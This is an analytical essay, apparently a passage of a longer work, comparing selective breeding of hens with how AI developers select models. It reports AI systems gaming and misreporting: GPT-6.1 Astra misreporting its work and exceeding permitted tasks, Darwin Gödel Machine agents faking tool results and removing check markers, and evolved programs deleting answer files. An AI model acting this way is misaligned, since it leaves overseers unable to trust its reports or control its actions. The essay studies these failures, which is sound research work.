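Deaths were 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages but only 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. An aggressive bird in a family cage lowers the scores of relatives that share many of its genes, so, in line with Hamilton's rule, some of the damage counts against those genes in the ranking.

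### What changed in the hens

Deaths are only an indirect measure of temperament, so Craig and Muir also observed how the three lines behaved (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). In cages of 12, the cage-selected hens committed the fewest aggressive acts and the commercial hens the most. But when the researchers staged contests between pairs of birds, the cage-selected hens were no gentler than the unselected ones. The cage-selected males were more aggressive than the unselected males and tended to dominate them.

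Muir's hens therefore behaved well in the situation he scored, but they were not gentle everywhere. This matters for AI because developers want honesty and restraint to hold in situations they never tested. Craig and Muir also found that young adult hens from all three lines behaved alike when housed alone, so a breeder who examined the birds one at a time would have missed the differences in behaviour that led to deaths.

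Developers who test AI agents one at a time could make the same mistake. An agent that works well alone might obstruct other agents on a shared task. Scoring whole teams could help, as scoring whole cages did, but it would reward agents only for working well with their teammates. Agents could cooperate well and still harm people outside the team, unless the score included that harm.

Selecting for output can make animals more or less aggressive. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites poultry studies in which selection for body weight reduced aggression and hens that used feed more efficiently were less aggressive. It also cites evidence that selection for egg production made hens more aggressive and that selection for lean growth made pigs more fearful. The effect depends on how temperament is linked to the trait being selected.

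Selecting for temperament may also reduce output. When each hen lived alone, the commercial line laid more than the cage-selected one. But the loss needn't be large. According to *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard* (Durham, 2009), a news release from the US Department of Agriculture's research service, the gentler hens still laid at the industry standard.

The breeding experiments support a narrower claim than Boudry and Friederich's. People can breed animals with a good temperament if they select for it directly, as Belyaev did, or if a bad temperament lowers the score they select on, as it did in Muir's shared cages. Foresight alone is not enough, because breeders who select only for output can get a temperament they would not have chosen.

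### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Whether the domestication argument applies to AI therefore depends on whether developers actually select on temperament. OpenAI gave a clear example on 28 September 2026, when it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because the model had failed to meet its standards for safety and alignment (how well a system does what its developers and users intend). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do.

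NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model did improve on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". A model that gives up less easily may also be more likely to go beyond what it has permission to do, although the published accounts don't establish that the two changes were connected.

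OpenAI rejected a model because of its dispositions, even though the model had become better at finishing tasks. It was under competitive pressure at the time, since Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day. This counts against the view that competition leaves developers no room to select for good behaviour.

But OpenAI was also under pressure to be careful. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that hundreds of the company's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test earlier in the summer, that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. Boudry and Friederich would count such pressure as part of domestication, because they expect regulators and the law to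 help determine which systems survive. But the pressure makes the decision to shelve the model weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without such scrutiny.

Selection also happens at points other than a model's release. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, citing *The New York Times*, describes the release as scrapped, but Asianet Newsable, relaying a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, says that OpenAI will keep the model's "base architecture" and use more reinforcement learning to develop later GPT-6 models. "Base architecture" probably means the trained base model, since reinforcement learning on an LLM normally starts from one.

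If so, the model's line continues. When Muir rejected a family of hens, it left no descendants in the next generation. OpenAI's decision is more like that of a breeder who refuses to sell a dog that bites but keeps breeding from its mother, which here is the base model. If GPT-6.1 Astra became deceptive during its later training, OpenAI may be able to avoid the problem by returning to the base model and changing what it rewards. But if the base model already had the tendency, the next version will start with it too.

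Training can also undo the gains from selection at release. Suppose that 40% of a developer's candidate models misreport their actions, and that release tests reduce this to 20% among the models it keeps. If the next round of training makes a quarter of the honest models dishonest, the share returns to 40%. The selection and transmission terms in the Price equation then cancel. The developer could keep rejecting bad models indefinitely without making later generations any more honest.

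GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, even though OpenAI tests for deception and says it holds released models to a high standard. Something in its development had made it more deceptive before the release tests detected the change. The next GPT-6 model from the same base will be a useful comparison, especially if OpenAI publishes results on the same tests and explains which rewards it changed.

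## Which unintended traits a criterion rewards

GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work and some hens killed one another, though neither OpenAI nor egg producers wanted these traits. The four views disagree about how typical such results are. The people doing the selecting have a manageable job if they mostly get what they asked for, plus a few harmless quirks, but if many of the resulting traits are unwanted, they have to look for traits they haven't thought of.

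### Evolved creatures and programs

The oldest evidence comes from evolutionary algorithms. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers whose algorithms surprised them.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some turned somersaults to keep moving. A tall body starts with potential energy that falling converts into speed, so these creatures scored well without being able to walk. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature use up this energy before scoring began.

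Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. The fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the fitness function to how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This time evolution produced creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long pole. They still couldn't jump, but they scored nearly ten times better by kicking off and toppling head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

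GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs, and its fitness function is the number of tests a program passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as being in order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score, so selection stopped.

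Another team wanted neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. The team rewarded networks for eating food, penalized them for eating poison, and changed which objects were edible every generation. The best networks ignored nearly everything they sensed, because food and poison always alternated and a network could score well by eating every second object. The team fixed this by randomizing the order.

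In each case the unwanted trait raised the score directly, and the researchers could see what had gone wrong once they looked. Changing the fitness function usually helped, though closing one loophole can leave another, as happened in Krcah's second attempt.

Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common surprise in their field. But they chose the accounts in their collection from 90 submissions, which people had sent in because they were surprising, and nobody counted the runs that went as planned. The collection therefore shows that such failures are easy to produce, but not how often they happen.

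### The Darwin Gödel Machine

More recent systems such as AlphaEvolve have an LLM write the variations. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes one such system, in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests the result.

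A run starts with one agent, an LLM with code that lets it run commands and edit files. The LLM stays fixed. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, producing a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Selection therefore works mainly through the choice of parents.

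After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks used from SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems, while the first agent solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Much of this improvement was general. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark that was not used to select it. When the researchers replaced its LLM with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with the same LLM.

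Some of the improvement may have been luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used for selection, about seven points more than on the full benchmark. The standard error for 50 tasks is also about seven points, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Choosing the agent with the highest score also tends to favour one that was lucky.

Zhang and colleagues found a clearer failure in a separate run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text without using the tool, for example reporting that all the tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers asked the system to evolve agents that prevented this. The agents' code added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, and the scoring code checked whether the LLM had copied those markers into its text. The maximum score was 2.

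One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, in a line of agents that tried methods such as deleting invented tool results. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, by removing the markers the check relied on, although its instructions said not to change them. Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking". They had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and report that hacking was more frequent when the code was visible.

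A rule that kept only the top scorer would have kept this agent over the one with a partial but real solution. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later system, chooses parents by how well their whole line of descendants performs, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a hack that descendants inherit would raise the whole line's scores.

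### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a useless trait that spread while nobody was looking for it. The company's models developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked its responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't alarmed at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found it concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality.

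The instructions for the Nerdy personality were to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as other responses. The instructions might explain some of this difference, but they contained nothing about goblins.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words.

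This figure is a share of datasets, not of responses, and doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that would produce 76.2% is 21, of which 16 would have favoured creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would favour creatures about once in 75 tries. With hundreds of datasets, a share as high as 76.2% would almost never occur by chance.

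OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given high rewards for creature metaphors. But the audit does not rule out that playful answers were more likely both to mention goblins and to earn a reward for playfulness, which would make goblins a hitchhiking trait. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training the model came to mention creatures more often without them too. Mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though they started from a much lower level without the instructions.

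OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. If some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, this training makes goblins more common in the next batch of answers, even if nothing rewards them at this stage. In the Price equation, the reward contributed to the selection term and the reused answers to the transmission term.

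OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. The company had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and later discovered many examples containing the two words in the fine-tuning data. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

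OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, 2026). The instruction hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the goblins back.

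This account convincingly explains where the habit started, but not how much each later step added to it. OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, and doesn't separate the habit's direct spread during reinforcement learning from the effect of reused answers.

### Why some habits spread and others don't

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on how such habits spread. They fine-tuned two small LLMs on four behaviours, such as including the word "Goblin" in every answer. For each behaviour, they trained 15 copies of each model, each with a different opening instruction, for a total of 120 trained models. They then tested every copy with the other instructions.

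When the training instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", the goblin habit spread widely. With some other training instructions, the habit appeared mostly when the model was given the same instruction again. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's default persona, the character it adopts without special instructions, influences all its answers, so training that changes this persona does too.

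A test of this idea measured how far each instruction moved the model's internal activity from its default state before training. The further the activity moved, the narrower the learned behaviour tended to be, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

Earlier training also affected how widely a behaviour spread. Zhao and colleagues trained some models on one behaviour with no special instruction, then on the same or a different behaviour under a particular instruction. In every combination they tried, the second behaviour spread more widely than it did without the first round. When both rounds taught the goblin habit, the gap between its frequency under the training instruction and its average frequency under others fell from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, so habits that look specific to one setting may spread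 further than developers expect.

These models were small and learned by imitation, so we can't infer from the results exactly what happened at OpenAI. The results do suggest that developers can limit the spread. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour under a reference persona. Reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every instruction they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

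### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could filter out references to goblins because the word was visible in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that contains no reference to it. They called this subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answers that weren't properly formatted numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. A "student", which started as a copy of the same model without the instruction, learned to imitate these lists. A control student learned from lists that an ordinary copy had written. Finally, the researchers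 asked both students to name their favourite animal.

Students often came to prefer the teacher's animal, and the effect could be even larger when the teacher preferred a person. One version of the model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that had been told to love him, compared with about 0.06% for the control. A reader would not have detected this preference in the numbers. When the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50.

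But the effect depended on the animal, the model and the type of data. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after learning from teachers that favoured them. Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. Lists of chess moves carried preferences less strongly than numbers did. Single-digit numbers carried more of the preference than three-digit ones, although the researchers had expected them to carry less because they leave less room for a hidden signal. Nobody has a good explanation for all of these results.

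A student may also pick up traits related to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that learning from a teacher with a preference for one colour often made a student more likely to name related colours.

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires its teacher's traits by imitation, without being selected for them. Selection can still start the process when a developer chooses a teacher because it is good at mathematics. The teacher's other dispositions may then pass to the student too, even if the developer has carefully checked the data.

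Imitation alone doesn't seem to make such traits grow indefinitely. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive generations of models, each learning from the one before. The traits faded or held steady in most runs, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing deteriorated. Unlike these traits, the goblins had the advantage of a reward that favoured them and reused answers that contained the word itself.

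### Choosing the best of many variants

Choosing among finished models can add unwanted traits even if training adds none. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent.

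*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many model variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

What the winner of such a contest is good at depends on what varies among the candidates. Suppose a variant's score $S$ is the sum of its quality $Q$ and its style $Y$, where style means anything that wins votes without making answers better. If quality and style are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), then

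$$\mathrm{E}(\Delta Q) = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_Y^2}\,\mathrm{E}(\Delta S)$$

where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the chosen variant exceeds the average variant, and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the standard deviations of quality and style. If the two vary equally, the fraction is one half. Half of the expected gain is quality and the other half is style, because a high score gives no indication of which one produced it.

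For example, suppose quality and style each have a standard deviation of 10 points, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 14.1. The best of 27 variants scores, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean, or about 28 points. About 14 of those points are quality and 14 are style. A company that could measure quality directly would gain 20 points of quality from the same 27 variants. With only two variants, the expected gain in score is eight points, of which four are style. Testing more variants increases the gains in both quality and style but doesn't change the proportion of each.

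If style varies twice as much as quality, it accounts for four fifths of the gain rather than half. If quality also tends to be lower when style is stronger, with a correlation of −0.6, choosing the highest score slightly lowers quality on average.

Luck also affects scores, because each variant receives a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, so publishing only the higher score would have been misleading. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but some of that difference may have been real.

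The size of this advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. LMArena, which runs the site, estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also argues that this effect disappears as new votes arrive, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

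LMArena is right about luck, because luck doesn't carry over to new votes. But its reply doesn't solve the problem of style. If voters prefer a certain style, new voters will probably prefer it too. More votes would make the score more precise, but wouldn't show how much of it comes from quality and how much from style.

Singh and colleagues provide some evidence that part of what wins votes on Chatbot Arena is specific to the site. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The Arena data may have taught the model a style, or real skill at the kinds of questions that Arena users ask.

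### Measuring how common unintended traits are

To estimate how much of a system's behaviour is unintended, researchers would need to choose which traits to examine without regard to how strange they look. They could list a large number of features before training, measure each one before and after, and report how many had changed. They would have to allow for false positives. If they tested 1,000 unchanged features, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50 would appear to have changed.

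*UNMASK* (2026) describes software that can help to compile the list. It searches for superficial features that predict which of two answers people prefer, without anyone specifying the features in advance. In one collection of preference data, headings predicted preferences on factual questions, and a teacher-like opening predicted them on mathematics questions. The method also tested 95 candidate features on questions about following precise instructions and found no significant ones. Null results like this are as important as positive ones for working out a rate, but collections of anecdotes leave them out.

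Researchers also need to establish what the criterion itself rewards. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses an LLM to add one feature to an answer while keeping its meaning and quality the same. If the score rises, the scorer rewards that feature directly. Many LLM developers use a reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, as the scorer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, flattery, overconfidence, the order of the answers and the style of particular models.

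A bias in the scorer doesn't guarantee that the trained model will acquire the trait it favours. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares two ways of training a small LLM to write using rewards from an automated judge. One method raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.51 to 13.58, while the other lowered it to 7.52. Models trained directly on their own judgements also began inserting stray symbols into stories. Researchers would therefore have to measure the scorer and the trained model separately.

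Repeating the training would show how much of the result is due to chance, as it does for evolutionary algorithms. In an informal experiment, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained one small LLM 60 times and let it choose its own rewards. The prompts came in the same order each time, but the results ranged from a model that claimed human feelings to one that praised its own answers as perfect. Large training runs are too expensive to repeat 60 times, but developers could repeat the later stages a few times, with and without a suspect reward.

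Finally, developers should publish absolute rates, because a 175% rise in mentions of goblins could mean going from 4 to 11 per million responses or from 4 to 11 per hundred. They should also record what they want before training begins. OpenAI wanted playful language and got goblins, which it clearly hadn't asked for, but it is much easier to argue afterwards about whether longer or more flattering answers were unintended.

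## When intelligence is worth its cost

A developer who rewards only finished tasks may get intelligence without asking for it, just as OpenAI got goblins. But intelligence takes far more resources than goblins, which take almost none. An animal needs energy to run a brain and time to learn, while an AI system needs computation, memory and training data. Selection favours intelligence only when it raises a candidate's fitness by more than these demands lower it.

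### A simple model

Suppose an environment is in its usual state with probability $p$ and in some other state the rest of the time. A fixed strategy always does what suits the usual state, so it succeeds with probability $p$. A learner finds out which state it is in and always succeeds, but pays a cost $c$, measured in the same units as success. Selection favours the learner when

$$1-c>p$$

If $c$ is 0.15, the learner's fitness is 0.85 in every environment. The fixed strategy's fitness is higher than that where $p$ is 0.9 (0.9 against 0.85) and lower where $p$ is 0.6 (0.6 against 0.85).

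Real learners also make mistakes. If a learner misjudges the state with probability $e$, the condition becomes $1-e-c>p$. An error rate of 0.1 lowers its fitness to 0.75, which is still higher than that of a fixed strategy at $p=0.6$. An error rate of 0.3 lowers it to 0.55, and the fixed strategy then has higher fitness in both environments.

A learner usually makes its mistakes early, so its fitness also depends on how long it lives. Suppose the state never changes during a learner's life, and the learner fails at its first two tasks and succeeds at the rest. Over ten tasks it succeeds 80% of the time, and subtracting the same cost of 0.15 leaves a fitness of 0.65. Over four tasks it succeeds only half the time, and its fitness is 0.35. Over 100 tasks it succeeds 98% of the time, and its fitness is 0.83.

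AI changes this calculation because copies of one trained model can serve millions of people, whereas every animal has to grow and train its own brain. If a model costs $100 million to train and answers 10 billion questions, training adds one cent to the cost of each answer. The computation needed for each answer doesn't fall as the model answers more questions, so a developer may still prefer a small model for routine ones.

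### Which kinds of change favour learning

Learning doesn't necessarily help in an unpredictable environment. Suppose one of two states is drawn at random before every task, the more likely one with probability $p$, and a learner assumes that the last state will occur again. The learner is right with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 0.52 when $p$ is 0.6. A fixed strategy that always assumes the more likely state is right with probability 0.6, so it does better even if learning uses no resources.

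*On the Evolution of Learning* makes the same point about a completely unpredictable world, where there is nothing to learn because the past contains no information about the future. It also describes the behavioural ecologist David Stephens's 1991 conclusion that learning is useful for dealing with events that change between generations but are regular within one. Animals could inherit the right behaviour if nothing changed between generations, and whatever they learned would soon be out of date if everything changed within a generation.

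Change between generations can also make average success misleading. Suppose all members of a generation face the same state, and the fixed strategy leaves one copy of itself in the usual state but only a tenth of a copy in the other. With $p$ at 0.9, it leaves 0.91 copies on average, against the learner's 0.85. But over ten generations, one of them unusual, the fixed strategy's population falls to 10% of its original size, while the learner's falls only to about 20%. The learner takes over despite its lower average because it avoids the rare, severe loss. A developer who chooses models by their average benchmark score gives little weight to avoiding such losses.

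The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in the 1990s that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with environmental complexity, meaning the variety of conditions it has to cope with. Staddon makes a related claim in *Adaptive Behavior and Learning*, that the more complex an animal's niche is, the more its adaptive behaviour depends on its past. Simple mechanisms don't disappear, though, since even people need reflexes.

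Godfrey-Smith's thesis explains what minds are for, but it doesn't imply that complex environments always produce them. A clam, for example, copes with many dangers by closing its shell. An AI system's relevant environment is the set of tasks that affect its score, so variety that never affects the score creates no selection pressure for intelligence.

### The Baldwin effect

Learning can also help evolution find solutions it would otherwise miss. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested this in 1896, and *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated it with a small simulation.

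Each simulated organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections. A separate gene for each connection made it present, made it absent or left it open for the organism to learn. Only one of the roughly one million ($2^{20}$) possible networks gave any advantage. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections was no fitter than one with none, so selection could not favour organisms that were closer to the correct network.

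An organism that could learn tried random settings for its open connections and kept any that produced the good network. An organism born with ten correct connections and ten open ones has 1,024 possible settings, and 1,000 random tries give it a 62% chance of finding the right one. With 11 open connections, the chance is only 39%. Being born closer to the solution therefore raises fitness, so selection can favour the correct genes a few at a time. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as giving value to an incomplete set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

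Evolution with learning found the good network after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never found it. Even if an organism had been born with the good network by chance, its offspring would probably not have inherited it, because mating with a different organism would have broken up the combination of genes.

The organisms passed on their genes but not what they had learned. Even so, correct genes gradually replaced many of the open ones because they made learning faster. The replacement slowed near the end because an organism with two open connections needs only four tries on average, so it gains little from being born with them set.

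Selection can therefore favour learning and later replace much of it with inborn behaviour. In the cost model, evolution improves the fixed strategy until learning no longer gives a net benefit. Inborn behaviour replaces learning only if the correct behaviour stays the same for long enough.

Hinton and Nowlan call their example extreme and unrealistic. They accept that the Baldwin effect matters little if evolution can reach good solutions through small improvements alone. In their example, learning could help only if the organisms could already recognise the good network when they found it.

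AI developers can preserve what a model has learned by copying its parameters, so they don't need the Baldwin effect to do so. They can also replace thinking with habit, for example by training a model to immediately give an answer it previously reached through long reasoning. If the model's tasks never change, the habit will do just as well with less computation.

### Other agents as part of the environment

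Competitors and partners can keep an environment changing. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, evolved small neural networks that played social games against one another. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Mutations could add nodes to a network, and the researchers measured intelligence by the number of nodes.

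The games selected for larger networks. According to Live Science's *Cooperating Mini-Brains Show How Intelligence Evolved*, McNally said that selection for intelligence could be greatest during the transition to a cooperative group. The cost model suggests a reason. If nearly every partner is an exploiter, a player needs little intelligence because it can always refuse to cooperate. If half are exploiters and half return favours, any fixed response is wrong half the time, so a network that can tell them apart has an advantage.

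Trinity College Dublin's *Trinity Researchers Show How Social Interaction and Teamwork Lead to Human Intelligence* (2012) called this "proof" that cooperation can drive the evolution of intelligence. The simulation shows that it can in a model, but a network with more nodes is not necessarily better at reaching many kinds of goals, and these networks played only two games.

### What a general agent has to know

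Long and varied tasks can also lead selection to favour at least one part of intelligence, knowledge of how the world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent can succeed at a wide enough range of multi-step goals only if its behaviour contains an accurate model of its environment. For every action and every pair of states, this model has an estimate, $\hat q$, of the true probability $q$ that the action leads from the first state to the second.

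The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

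Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can then work out the probabilities with an error of at most

$$|\hat q-q|\le\sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.37 for an agent that can manage goals of depth 5, and at most 0.11 for depth 50.

The proof relies on goals that force the agent to choose between two options. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. A robot succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than $k$ times. Blue succeeds 65% of the time when $k$ is 6, but only 38% when $k$ is 7. A competent robot therefore presses blue when $k$ is 6 and red when $k$ is 7, and from this switch we can infer that the door opens on about 70% of pushes.

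The agent may know very little about rare events. If an event has a probability of 1%, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ at depth 50 could misjudge it by two percentage points, twice the probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model to perform perfectly on goals that concern only the next state.

They tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

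*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and agents that act partly at random. For random agents, $\delta$ has to be below one half, because an agent that knew nothing about the door could choose between the red and blue buttons by tossing a coin, push the door as required, and succeed at least half as often as the best agent.

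These results strongly support the claim that intelligence is useful as a means. If a fitness function requires success at many long tasks, any winner must have a world model, however it was trained. But the theorem assumes success and does not account for its cost. If one agent finishes 90% of its tasks for $10 each and another finishes 60% for 10 cents each, customers may well buy the second.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. A table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would contain the same information, though hardly anyone would call it intelligent. In practice such a table would be far too big to store or learn, so selection for many long tasks probably favours more compact representations of the world.

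Developers have begun to cite the theorem as a reason to train world models deliberately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, cites it when presenting a language model trained to predict how an agent's environment will respond. Such training may be efficient, but the theorem doesn't show that it is necessary, since a sufficiently general agent would acquire a world model without it.

### Whether fitness beats truth

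A theorem from the study of perception seems to point the other way. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, argue that natural selection doesn't favour seeing the world as it is. Their co-author Donald Hoffman, a psychologist, compares perception to a computer's desktop, whose icons are useful because they hide what happens inside the machine. Mark et al. (2010) add that such an interface needs less information and so saves time and energy.

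The theorem compares two strategies. The "truth" strategy is to work out the most probable state of the world and act as if it were certain. The "fitness-only" strategy is to consider every possible state and choose the option with the highest average payoff. Prakash and colleagues illustrate the difference with three foods that can each produce either of two sensations, here called red and green.

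| Food | Share of all food | Fitness from eating it | Chance of looking red | Chance of looking green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Red food is most likely to be B, which is worth 4, and green food is most likely to be C, which is worth 3. The truth strategy compares only these two values, so it always chooses red food, which yields 5 on average. The fitness-only strategy also accounts for the 20% chance that green food is A, so it chooses green food, which yields 6.6 on average.

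According to the theorem, if there are $|X|$ possible sensations, the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates for at least a fraction

$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

of all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities. This is a third with four sensations and 98% with 100. To reach the figure, the proof counts the ways in which the two strategies could pick the same option, as though their choices were unrelated. But both strategies use the same probabilities and the same fitness function, so they may agree much more often. If every sensation has only one possible cause, they always agree.

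The name of the theorem is also misleading. The fitness-only strategy needs accurate information about the world, including how common each food is and how often it looks red or green. The truth strategy loses because it throws most of this information away. Prakash and colleagues say they put both strategies in this framework only to compare them fairly, and that they don't believe perception works out the true state of the world at all. But then the theorem can't show that an organism without accurate probabilities would win.

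Another criticism is that the theorem considers only one goal at a time. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. The frog could safely perceive fresh water and very salty water as the same when choosing where to lay its eggs. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell the two apart to find food.

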